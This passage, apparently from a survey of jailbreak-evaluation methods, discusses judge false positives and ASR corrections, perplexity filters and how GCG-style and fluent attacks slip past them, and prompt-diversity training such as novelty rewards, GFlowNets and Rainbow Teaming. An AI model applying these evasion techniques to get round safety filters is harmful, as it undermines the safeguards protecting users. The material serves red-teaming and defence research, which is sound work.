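A generator may produce a prompt for a milder behaviour than the original. In the bookshop example, it might produce a question about how detective novels usually end, instead of how a particular one ends. The chatbot is allowed to answer that question, but an inaccurate judge might flag the answer because it describes an ending.

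Some examples in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* drift in this way. One prompt asks for an alert about a crime, while the original behaviour asks for the message that would commit it. The diffusion model is particularly prone to drift because nothing requires it to preserve the request. Training on a judge's score may increase drift, and the IHO researchers suspected this had happened with their trained version of PAIR.

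A drifted prompt can still draw an answer that fulfils the original behaviour, so the answer matters more than the wording of the prompt. Both human audits gave the labeller the original request with the answer, which should have exposed most of the drift. A study can also check for it more directly:

- A person reads each successful prompt and decides whether a complete answer to it would fulfil the original behaviour.
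- The evaluator puts the milder question to the target in plain words. If the target answers it, the generated prompt did not bypass anything.
- The evaluator sends the target JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts and has the judge score the answers against the harmful behaviours. Nearly every answer that the judge flags is a false positive, which gives an estimate of ε for harmless answers on the same topic.

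The last check needs few human labels, and an evaluator could repeat it for each target.

### Correcting the ASR for precision

The simplest correction multiplies the measured ASR by the judge's precision, as both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend. This is too harsh if a behaviour has several flagged answers with independent errors, because only one of them needs to be harmful. The IHO researchers therefore use

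corrected ASR = average over behaviours of 1 − (1 − p)^K,

where p is the precision and K is the number of flagged answers for the behaviour.

Suppose p is 0.3 and four behaviours have 0, 1, 3 and 10 flagged answers. The measured ASR is 75%. The four terms in the formula are 0, 0.3, 0.66 and 0.97, so the corrected ASR is 48%. Multiplying the measured ASR by p gives 22.5%.

The formula with K assumes that the judge's mistakes on a behaviour are independent. But the judge may misjudge all ten answers for the same reason. If every behaviour's flagged answers are either all harmful or all harmless, simple multiplication gives the right expected value. In most cases, the true value probably lies between the two figures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per behaviour before accepting a success, but this helps only to the extent that the mistakes are independent.

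The precision, p, has to be estimated from human labels for the same attack, target and threshold, because it falls when real successes are rare. A small sample of labels makes p uncertain, which biases the formula with K slightly downwards. Neither correction recovers harmful answers that the judge missed.

### More judges and repeated judgements

A second judge can reveal whether an attack has learned to exploit the first. The IHO paper used HarmBench's judge for this check. That judge was more lenient than StrongREJECT on untrained diffusion, giving higher ASRs than StrongREJECT did at a threshold of 0.8, but stricter on hardened models in the diffusion study, where StrongREJECT's threshold was 0.5.

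Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges often make the same mistakes. On some behaviours in the Coin Flip audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. When three of the four judges had misjudged an answer, the fourth judge's accuracy fell well below its usual level, in one case from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the fourth judge's accuracy would have stayed about the same.

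Judges that sample their verdicts may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if all of several repeated evaluations find harm. If a judge has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless answer each time, three evaluations reduce this to 0.1%. Repetition doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, and it may discard real successes that the judge flags only some of the time.

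Another way to limit false positives is to have the judge assess only one answer per behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare having the judge choose the best of N answers with having a separate scorer choose one for the judge to assess. With a separate scorer, the judge has one chance to make a mistake instead of N. The benefit is smaller if the scorer favours the same answers that the judge misclassifies.

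### Choosing behaviours that are easier to judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also introduces ReliableBench, the 41 of its 100 behaviours on which the judges were most accurate. Restricting the audit to these raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new answers may be lower.

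Even at 70%, many answers are flagged by mistake. Selecting behaviours this way also changes what the benchmark measures. Subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, and a benchmark that omits it could make a model look safe when it is vulnerable to such requests.

### A score without a threshold

The IHO researchers developed a metric, Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS), that avoids choosing a single threshold or budget. It averages the expected ASR over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and all budgets from one attempt up to the number recorded. Averaging over thresholds turns the expected ASR at a given budget into the expected best score, so for each behaviour

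EVUS = average, over n = 1, …, m, of the expected best score among n attempts,

where m is the number of recorded attempts. The final figure is the mean over behaviours.

In one of the researchers' examples, one generator scores 0.49 on all four attempts at a behaviour, and another scores 0.51 once and 0 three times. At a threshold of 0.5, their ASRs are 0% and 100%. The consistent generator's expected best score is 0.49 for any number of attempts, so its EVUS is 0.49. The other's expected best score is 0.1275 with one attempt, 0.255 with two, 0.3825 with three and 0.51 with four, so its EVUS is about 0.32. EVUS therefore rewards consistency and avoids the jump at the threshold.

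The researchers also list false positives among the reasons for replacing ASR, but EVUS does little to correct for them. Suppose that a harmless generator makes 512 attempts per behaviour and the judge mistakenly gives 0.5% of the answers a score of 0.9. By the researchers' formula for such cases, the generator's EVUS would be about 0.58, close to the 0.57 that untrained diffusion had on Circuit Breakers.

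Attacks with similar EVUS can also elicit serious harm at very different rates. On Circuit Breakers, PAIR's EVUS was 0.58, practically the same as untrained diffusion's, but at the stricter threshold PAIR's ASR was 5% and untrained diffusion's was 32%. PAIR evidently drew many mildly harmful answers and few serious ones. EVUS is a useful supplement to ASR at a stated threshold and budget, but an evaluator who needs to know how often an attack elicits serious harm shouldn't rely on EVUS alone.

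For hardened targets, human labelling may be more practical than any of these corrections, because the judge flags few answers. For untrained diffusion on Circuit Breakers, 65 labels covered every flagged answer. An evaluator who only wants the ASR can stop labelling a behaviour once one answer is found harmful, and use the time saved to label a random sample of the answers the judge rejected.

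## Perplexity as a measure of naturalness

A filter can reject a prompt as gibberish before it reaches the target model, and many such filters measure perplexity. Researchers also cite low perplexity as evidence that a generator's prompts are natural, meaning that a person might plausibly have written them. This is a stronger claim than that the prompts can pass a filter, which only has to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

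### The formula

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all n tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 2.07, and exp(2.07) is about 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

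### Scoring model, length and window

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that computes it. If the fourth token belongs to the name of a character in a novel, a model that has learned more about the novel might give it a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02, which would lower the text's perplexity to about 4.5. Models also split text into tokens differently. If another model gave the whole text the same probability as the original model did, but divided it into five tokens, the perplexity would be about 5.3.

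Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), papers on attacks usually compute perplexity with the target model, while papers on defences more often use one common model for all prompts. An adversarial prompt may therefore have low perplexity in the paper that introduces it but be blocked by a filter that uses another model, or have high perplexity in the paper and pass the filter.

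A single unlikely token greatly raises the perplexity of a short text. If the last of the four tokens had a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity would rise from 8 to 25. The same change to one token in a text of forty would raise the perplexity by only 12%.

An attacker can benefit from this. Suppose a suffix of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000 and follows a request of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt has a perplexity of 316. If the request is 180 tokens long instead, the figure drops to about 35, although the suffix is just as strange. Many filters therefore compute perplexity over a sliding window of w tokens and use the highest value they find. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives this as

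PPL_max(x) is the maximum over j of exp( −(1/w) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ), where the sum runs over t from j to j + w − 1.

A window of 20 tokens would recover the 5,000 in both cases. But a short window, like a short text, makes the measure more sensitive to a single rare word in a harmless prompt.

*LatentBreak* (2025) compares three perplexity detectors. The first averages over the whole prompt using the target model, the second uses a sliding window with the same model, and the third uses a sliding window with a separate model. Some models were worse than others at identifying the adversarial part. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* tries to classify each token as adversarial or not, using its probability and the tokens around it.

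### The first filters

Two groups tested perplexity filters within weeks of the publication of GCG, the gradient search that appends unreadable suffixes to prompts. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used the target model to measure perplexity, either over the whole prompt or over windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. On five open models, almost no GCG prompt passed either filter.

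Every plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench passed the filter by construction. The filter detects only unusual text, so handling harmful intent is left to the target model's own safety training.

The cost was in false alarms. Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. This is the share that each filter flagged:

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
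|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| MPT | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

Every row used the same instructions and the same rule for setting the threshold, so the differences come from the scoring models. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting about one in ten harmless queries would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

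Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from several datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200, not counting those whose suffix was still the algorithm's starting text. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of the highest-scoring ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a whole request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set.

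The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexities were in the same range as those of ordinary prompts, so no perplexity threshold would have separated the two.

### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker can also search for suffixes that pass. Jain and colleagues added a second term to GCG's loss,

(1 − λ) × (loss on the affirmative opening) + λ × (log-perplexity of the prompt),

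and tried several values of λ. At λ = 0.1 almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. As they raised λ further, the attack soon became less effective than sending the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat. It raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

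Jain and colleagues cautioned that this might reflect weak optimisers rather than a strong defence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) suggests this caution was justified. Its test case is a model that should never output the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary prompts from adversarial suffixes until the attack took perplexity into account. The adapted prompts then had much lower perplexity than natural ones. Getting a model to write one forbidden word is presumably easier than getting a page of harmful instructions, so the optimiser had more freedom to make the text predictable. Even so, the result shows that low perplexity does not prove that a person wrote the prompt.

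### Counting word pairs instead

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, object to using a large language model as the scorer at all. Its values are not comparable across models, and nobody can easily explain why a particular prompt scored high. They replace it with an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token from how often it follows the previous few tokens in a very large collection of text. With pairs of tokens, the estimate is

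p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) ≈ (number of times xᵢ₋₁ xᵢ occurs) / (number of times xᵢ₋₁ occurs).

The perplexity formula stays the same, but a pair that never occurs needs a small positive probability, or the perplexity would be infinite. Anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt score high and where in the collection those pairs are common.

A measure that doesn't depend on the target also allows a fairer comparison of attacks. Boreiko and colleagues adapted several well-known attacks to meet the same limit on n-gram perplexity, then compared their success rates. These were lower than the original papers had reported. More surprisingly, attacks that search over tokens did better than those in which a language model writes the prompt. GCG's text is therefore unreadable partly because the ordinary version of the attack doesn't require it to be readable. A readable generator's advantage over ordinary GCG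 on a filtered target may disappear when GCG also has to pass the filter.

A string can consist entirely of common pairs and mean nothing, so pair counts set only a weak minimum standard for naturalness, though this is enough for comparing attacks.

### What fluent attacks do to a filter

More recent work mostly confirms that these filters detect only one kind of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of semantic jailbreaks, which rely on meaning and framing instead of odd strings. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The paper treats this as a failure of deployment rather than design, because the detector works on the attacks it was built for.

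*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found something similar for short suffixes that take little compute to generate and work on many requests. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 for the whole prompt, which Alon and Kamfonas had found best, was not sufficient to stop them. Many of these suffixes have perplexities that overlap with those of ordinary instructions, though some variants scored 720 or 3,086 when scored alone. The paper suggests that a defender could catch some of the suffixes this filter misses by scoring only the suffix and comparing it with short harmless text, but it didn't test this. The defender would also have to work out where the request ends and the suffix begins.

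PAIR's prompts are fluent too, and a perplexity filter left its success rate in JailbreakBench unchanged.

### The diffusion model's prompts

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues claim that the prompts generated by their diffusion attack are natural and have low perplexity. They computed the prompts' perplexity under the target model and compared its distribution with those of three other sets of prompts: harmless prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of chat conversations; prompts that people wrote for the Dolly dataset; and the original harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The distributions were similar. Lüdke and colleagues conclude that the attacks "remain semantically meaningful" and that simple defences based on likelihood are unlikely to catch them.

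They didn't run a filter, so the second conclusion is an inference from the overlap. The inference is reasonable for a whole-prompt filter that uses the same scoring model, because if two distributions coincide, any threshold that rejects many attacks will reject about as many ordinary prompts. The inference is weaker for a windowed filter, because a prompt with ordinary average perplexity can contain a short stretch of nonsense.

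It is also unclear whether the prompts in the plot are successful attacks. Lüdke and colleagues describe them only as samples from the diffusion model, and most samples from an untrained generator fail. If the successful prompts were less natural than the rest, the plot would make the attack look harder to filter than it is. An evaluator could settle this by running a filter at a stated false-positive rate and reporting the attack success rate (ASR) among the prompts that pass.

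A filter that stops most of the prompts may not stop the attack. Suppose that the coverage α is 0.02 for some behaviour, that a filter rejects 90% of the prompts, and that a prompt's chance of success is independent of its perplexity. The effective α is then 0.002, and the chance that at least one of 2,000 prompts succeeds is still 98%. An attacker who knows the scoring model can also apply the filter first and send only the prompts that pass, without using queries to the target on the rest. A filter therefore has to reject nearly all of the successful prompts to defeat a generator that draws thousands of samples.

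### Training for low perplexity

An evaluator can train a generator to write predictable prompts. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025) use preference learning to train an attacker model for both high ASR and low perplexity. They give two reasons for wanting low perplexity besides getting past filters: such prompts are more likely to come up in harmless use, and they are more useful as negative examples for teaching a model what to avoid. Perez and colleagues (2022) insisted on well-formed questions for a reason similar to the first.

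Hardy and colleagues report an attack success rate 5.1 times as high on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with inputs that are 2.1 times as likely under the frozen model. The size of the drop in perplexity depends on whether the second figure applies to each token or to the whole text. Perplexity falls by more than half if each token is 2.1 times as likely on average, but by under 4% if a whole text of 20 tokens is.

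Changing a single setting in ASTPrompter produced a range of attackers, and those with lower perplexity also had a lower ASR. Plotting this tradeoff for every generator would be useful, because a single pair of perplexity and ASR values isn't enough to tell whether an attack is both more fluent and stronger than another or only trades one quality for the other.

VERA, the method that trains a generator towards the distribution of successful prompts, makes the same trade within its objective. One of its terms is log P(x), the log-probability of the prompt under the original language model, and from the formula above

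log P(x) = −n × log PPL(x).

Rewarding this term therefore penalises perplexity, and penalises it more heavily in longer prompts.

The other generators get their fluency from the text they start with. GASP learns from readable suffixes that an uncensored model wrote, and LIAR uses whatever GPT-2 writes after the request. Text that a model has generated usually has low perplexity under that same model, so LIAR's suffixes should score especially low on a filter that also uses GPT-2, such as Alon and Kamfonas's. A score from an unrelated model would be better evidence of naturalness.

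### Perplexity of the answers

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the IHO researchers plotted the perplexity of the prompts against the perplexity of the target's answers, before and after training. The target was Qwen 2.5 7B.

Before training, the prompts varied widely in perplexity, with a long tail of very high values. The generator was an untrained diffusion model of the same kind as in the diffusion study, so this result qualifies that study's findings. Most of its prompts may resemble ordinary text, but a perplexity filter would still catch some. Many of the target's answers also had high perplexity, and the judge gave most of these low scores. After six cycles of training, the incoherent answers had largely disappeared, and the generator had moved towards prompts that draw fluent and harmful answers.

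It makes sense that the perplexity of answers is more informative than that of prompts. StrongREJECT scores answers higher for specific and convincing content, which gibberish rarely has. An odd-looking prompt, such as one with a GCG suffix, can still draw a clear answer. The result may not hold with every judge, since Llama Guard tended to score gibberish as harmful. Evaluators using such a judge could compute the perplexity of flagged answers and send those with the highest perplexity for human labelling first.

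### Predictable text and natural text

Repetition is the clearest case where predictable text is unnatural. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 50, and a text consists of that sentence ten times in a row. If the model gives each token in the last nine copies a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.5. A perplexity filter would therefore rate the repeated text as far more ordinary than the single sentence, although nobody would call it natural.

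The starting suffix in GCG, a row of twenty exclamation marks, also lowers perplexity. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that still ended with it had a GPT-2 perplexity below 18, lower than that of any real attack. One of Lüdke and colleagues' example prompts describes its scenario twice in almost the same words. The second description must be very easy to predict, which would lower the perplexity of the whole prompt. We can't tell from overlapping perplexity distributions how often this happens.

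The opposite error, in which text that people really type into chatbots has high perplexity, is at least as common. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities for code, mathematical expressions, misspelt English, irregular symbols and languages other than English, especially in single words or short phrases. A filter with one threshold for everyone would therefore tend to reject prompts from programmers and people who don't write in English more often than prompts from others.

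*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) has a neat example with GPT-2:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The last text contains a typing error that any reader would understand, yet its perplexity is more than seven times that of the first. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but has much less effect on perplexity. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice an attack. Best-of-N scrambles the characters of the plain request, so its prompts are probably like the last text, often readable but hard to predict.

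Determining whether prompts look natural to people requires asking people. Lüdke and colleagues did not collect readability ratings, and the annotator in the IHO audit did not see the generated prompts. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attempts to manipulate automated judges through the text they evaluate, offers some related evidence. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks looked for signs of manipulation. They detected between 95% and 100% of the attacks that insert formulaic phrases, but only 49% of those that pad the text. For a subtler attack, they marked 14% of the responses as manipulated, hardly more than the 12% for untouched responses.

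Those annotators were reading responses, so the rates don't apply to jailbreak prompts, but the same design would work. An evaluator could mix successful generated prompts with prompts from real users, matched for topic and perplexity, and ask people who don't know the sources to pick out the generated ones. If they did no better than chance, it would be justified to call the generated prompts natural. If they did much better, they must have noticed differences that perplexity doesn't measure.

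### How many alarms would be right?

Even where perplexity does separate attacks from ordinary prompts, attacks are rare, and a small false-positive rate then produces a great many false alarms. Suppose that a service receives a million harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and that its filter catches 90 of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only

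90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

of its alarms are right. With the 6% false-positive rate that Jain and colleagues measured on average for whole prompts, the share would be about 0.15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the filter could flag no more than 90 of the million harmless prompts, or about one in 11,000.

Such a filter can still be useful as a first stage. Attacks are about 90 times as common among the flagged prompts as in the traffic as a whole, so a slower, more accurate check would have to examine only 1% of the traffic to find 90% of the attacks. This advantage depends on the attacks having unusual perplexity. If a generator's prompts have the same perplexity distribution as ordinary text, the filter will flag only 1% of them, and the second stage will find no more attacks among the flagged prompts than in a random sample of the same size.

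## Diversity: how different the prompts are

A generator can write fluent prompts that are all very similar. An evaluator who sends a thousand near-copies of one prompt tests only one weakness, and a developer who fixes it may think the model is safer than it is. Near-copies also waste attempts because they tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them would do little better than ten replies to a single prompt.

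### Four measures

The most common measure is the *mean pairwise embedding distance*. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the prompts have little in common. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. If three prompts have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the mean is 0.6 even though two of the prompts are nearly identical.

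The mean distance between pairs of prompts barely rises once a set contains more than a few kinds of prompt. Suppose a large set consists of k equally large groups, where prompts are identical within a group and 0.9 apart between groups. Two random prompts come from different groups with probability 1 − 1/k, so the mean distance is 0.9 × (1 − 1/k). This gives 0.45 for two groups, 0.81 for ten and 0.89 for a hundred, so a set with ten kinds of attack scores nearly the same as one with a hundred.

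*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "How does it end?" to "How did it end?" takes three character edits. Changing the original question to "What happens on the last page?" takes many more, although a chatbot that answers one would probably answer the other.

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the prompts in a set share phrases. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that is high when a text shares many short runs of words with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each prompt, using the other prompts in the set as references, and averages the results, so a lower figure means more variety. A larger set offers more chances of a match, so self-BLEU is comparable only between sets of similar size.

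The *root type-token ratio* is the number of distinct tokens divided by the square root of the total number of tokens. A text of 16 tokens, 12 of them distinct, has a ratio of 12 / √16 = 3. Repeating the same text four times gives 64 tokens, still with 12 distinct, and the ratio falls to 12 / √64 = 1.5.

### Two measures that disagree

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues plotted the embedding similarities between pairs of prompts for each attack. They report that their diffusion model's prompts were the most diverse, but give no summary figures. Some of the baselines had little chance of scoring well on this measure, since GCG changes only a short suffix after the request and Best-of-N only scrambles the request's characters. Comparing the diffusion model's prompts with the paraphrases would be more informative. When Lüdke and colleagues fixed the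 opening words of the prompt, the samples were less varied and the attack success rate (ASR) fell, partly because the model sometimes wrote a refusal straight after the fixed opening.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports the diversity of prompts from an untrained diffusion generator. When the researchers reduced the number of tokens it filled in at each step from eight to one, the root type-token ratio more than doubled, from 2.09 to 5.36, but the mean embedding distance between prompts hardly changed, staying between about 0.86 and 0.89.

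The measures probably disagree because they measure different things. A diffusion model that fills in eight tokens at once chooses each one independently of the other seven, so it can easily repeat a word several times. If the ratio was computed separately for each 64-token prompt, a typical prompt went from about 17 distinct tokens to about 43. Less repetition within prompts doesn't necessarily make them differ more from each other. The mean distance, near 0.87, may also be close to its maximum, in which case it couldn't have risen much even if the generator had produced many new kinds of prompt.

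When the IHO researchers trained the generator, token diversity fell and semantic diversity rose, while the share of empty prompts dropped to zero. One would expect this if training removed both gibberish, which contains many odd tokens, and empty prompts, which are all identical. An evaluator who measured only token diversity would have concluded that training made the prompts less varied.

The same ambiguity affects their evidence of collapse. At the highest of four learning rates, the token ratio dropped sharply, and the researchers suggest that the generator had collapsed onto a narrow set of prompts. But the ratio would also drop if each prompt repeated its own words more often, so the embedding distance would have been a useful check.

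### All prompts, successful prompts and weaknesses

Diversity measured over all of a generator's prompts is easy to inflate. Suppose every prompt is on topic and the mean distance between prompts is 0.2. If half of them are replaced with gibberish or questions about unrelated subjects, each 0.9 from every other prompt, only a quarter of the pairs still consist of two on-topic prompts. The mean distance rises to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.73, although the generator has gained no new attack. Prompts that drift from the original request also raise the mean distance. This concern applies to the plot by Lüdke and colleagues because most of an untrained generator's prompts fail.

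Diversity can be measured among only the successful prompts, which leaves out the failed ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) does this at a range of thresholds for success. Its results show that the number of successes matters too. Against one target, a generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had high embedding diversity, but few of its prompts passed the higher thresholds. Three successes that happen to be unlike each other can have a higher mean distance than three hundred that include many more kinds of attack.

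Successful prompts can differ in wording and still exploit the same weakness. In the bookshop example, requests for a study guide, a lesson plan and a book-club handout might all work because the chatbot treats teaching material as harmless. Their embeddings would be some distance apart, but one fix might stop them all. Counting weaknesses therefore requires judging why each prompt works. Researchers usually sort the prompts by strategy instead.

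### How training narrows a generator

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a generator because it rewards only the average result. Suppose one kind of prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Any mixture of the two succeeds less often than the first alone, so a generator that maximises its success rate will eventually write only the first. Even if both worked equally well, the generator would earn no extra reward for writing both. The questions about something "invisible" in the work of Perez and colleagues were an early example of this narrowing.

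Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the process in detail. In three training runs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to attack Phi-4-mini, which in turn learned to refuse the successful attacks. The generator's only reward was success. After each update, Tava had it write eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours, measured the mean embedding distance within each behaviour, and compared the total with that of the untrained generator. After 24 updates, the results were:

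| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding spread, relative to the untrained generator | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| The same, comparing prompts of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Behaviours where the first prompt succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviours where the first prompt succeeded, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

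(The success rates are against the original Phi-4-mini, without its new training. The strategy shares count successes during training, against the version that was learning to refuse.)

The table includes the second row because longer prompts are closer together in embedding space, whatever their content. Before training, pairs in the longest third were about a fifth closer than pairs in the shortest third, and in two of the runs the average length roughly doubled. Length therefore explains some of the decline but not most of it.

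With eight attempts per behaviour, the ASR reached 100% in every run, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in spread. In the first two runs, the spread rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value before declining, so an evaluator who checked it only early in training could have been falsely reassured.

The spread fell by the same amount in Runs 1 and 3, but Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family of strategies, which presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while Run 3 had four families with between 17% and 32% each. Embedding distance therefore doesn't measure how many strategies a generator still uses. Tava assigned the families automatically, using the same embedding model to find the closest of seven short descriptions, and no person checked the labels.

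Only 20 of the untrained generator's 624 prompts succeeded, so the variety in its prompts was almost entirely variety among failures. For successful prompts alone, the exponential of the entropy of the strategy shares gives an effective number of strategies, just as perplexity does for tokens. Over the three runs together, this number was 2.2 for the untrained generator, 3.8 early in training and 3.0 at the end. The first figure is unreliable because it is based on only 20 successes. Training seems to have narrowed the range of successful strategies from its early peak, but there is no sign that the range ended up smaller than the untrained generator's.

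Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the spread had fallen below the chosen threshold. Stopping then makes the decline look somewhat more certain than it is. Tava also didn't do a run against a fixed target, so the experiment can't show whether training the attacker and defender together made the decline worse.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct way to make the prompts more diverse is to reward the generator for novelty. Hong and colleagues add two novelty terms to the usual reward: the negative of a prompt's self-BLEU against all the generator's earlier prompts, and the negative of its embedding similarity to them. The reward for a kind of prompt falls as the generator repeats it, which pushes the generator toward other kinds. They also add an entropy bonus like the one in VERA.

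Simpler changes did not work as well. A higher sampling temperature raised diversity, but much less than the novelty terms did. A larger penalty for diverging from the original model also raised diversity, but made the prompts succeed less often. The entropy bonus alone did not change self-BLEU. These results suggest that adding randomness is less effective than keeping track of what the generator has already tried. Rewarding varied *answers* from the target didn't produce varied prompts either, since the generator could reuse old prompts that happened to get different answers.

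With all the terms included, the generator succeeded as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a text-completion task, and more often against two instruction-following models. Its prompts were more diverse in every case. Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2, but their published examples are unconvincing. In one, the prompt is a question about the best time the model ever had playing college football, and Llama 2 replies that college football is not a real or safe activity. The toxicity classifier gave this reply a 51% probability of being toxic, and gave 94% to a similarly confused answer about becoming a doctor. Most readers would call both answers strange refusals. A generator rewarded for novelty may be especially good at finding new kinds of error in the classifier that scores its results.

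Jailbreak-R1, the 2025 method from the comparison at 512 attempts, is a successor to this approach, since one of its training stages rewards diversity.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that novelty rewards are hard to balance. In their experiments, generators trained with these rewards either collapsed onto similar prompts or wrote varied prompts that didn't work. They instead use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If one kind of prompt succeeded 60% of the time and another 50%, the generator would keep writing both, in a ratio of 6 to 5.

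The training loss for a prompt x is

( log Z + log g(x) − log R(x) )²,

where g(x) is the generator's probability of writing x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only if g(x) = R(x) / Z, which is the proportional distribution. It applies to any prompt, whoever wrote it and whenever, so the generator can keep learning from good prompts that it found much earlier.

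The reward combines harm and plausibility:

R(x) = harm(x)^(1/β) × p(x)^(1/γ),

where p(x) is the prompt's probability under the original language model. (The harm term is, more exactly, a geometric average over several answers.) The exponents matter a great deal. With β = 1 and equal plausibility, the better of the two kinds makes up 55% of the prompts. With β = 0.1 it makes up 86%, and with much smaller values the generator collapses again. The plausibility term has its own problem, because the probability of a whole prompt falls with every added token. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with nearly equal harm scores whose log-probability terms were −26, −83 and −88. Unless γ is large, the generator will almost never write the second or third.

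Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They keep every first-stage prompt that passes separate thresholds for harm and plausibility, then go back to the original model and train it to imitate them all equally. This takes less than 5% of the total training time. They report that, across five target models, the resulting prompts were more diverse and more effective than those from the other methods they tested. Most of this work concerns toxic replies in general rather than the specific harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench.

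*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) applies the same idea after fine-tuning the generator on labelled examples of attacks. This should help with the shortage of early successes, though it may limit the generator to the kinds of attack in those examples.

### Filling an archive

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps prompts varied without changing the generator's weights. It stores them in a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, with at most one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, the method picks a prompt from the grid and a destination cell, usually one without a good prompt yet. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style. If the new wording is too close to the old, the method discards the rewrite. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer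 to the cell's current prompt. The method keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid (not of the behaviours) worked on Llama 2 7B and on Llama 3 8B, according to GPT-4. Starting each prompt from scratch and rewriting prompts only within their own cells both did worse, so a trick that works for one kind of harm often seems to help with another.

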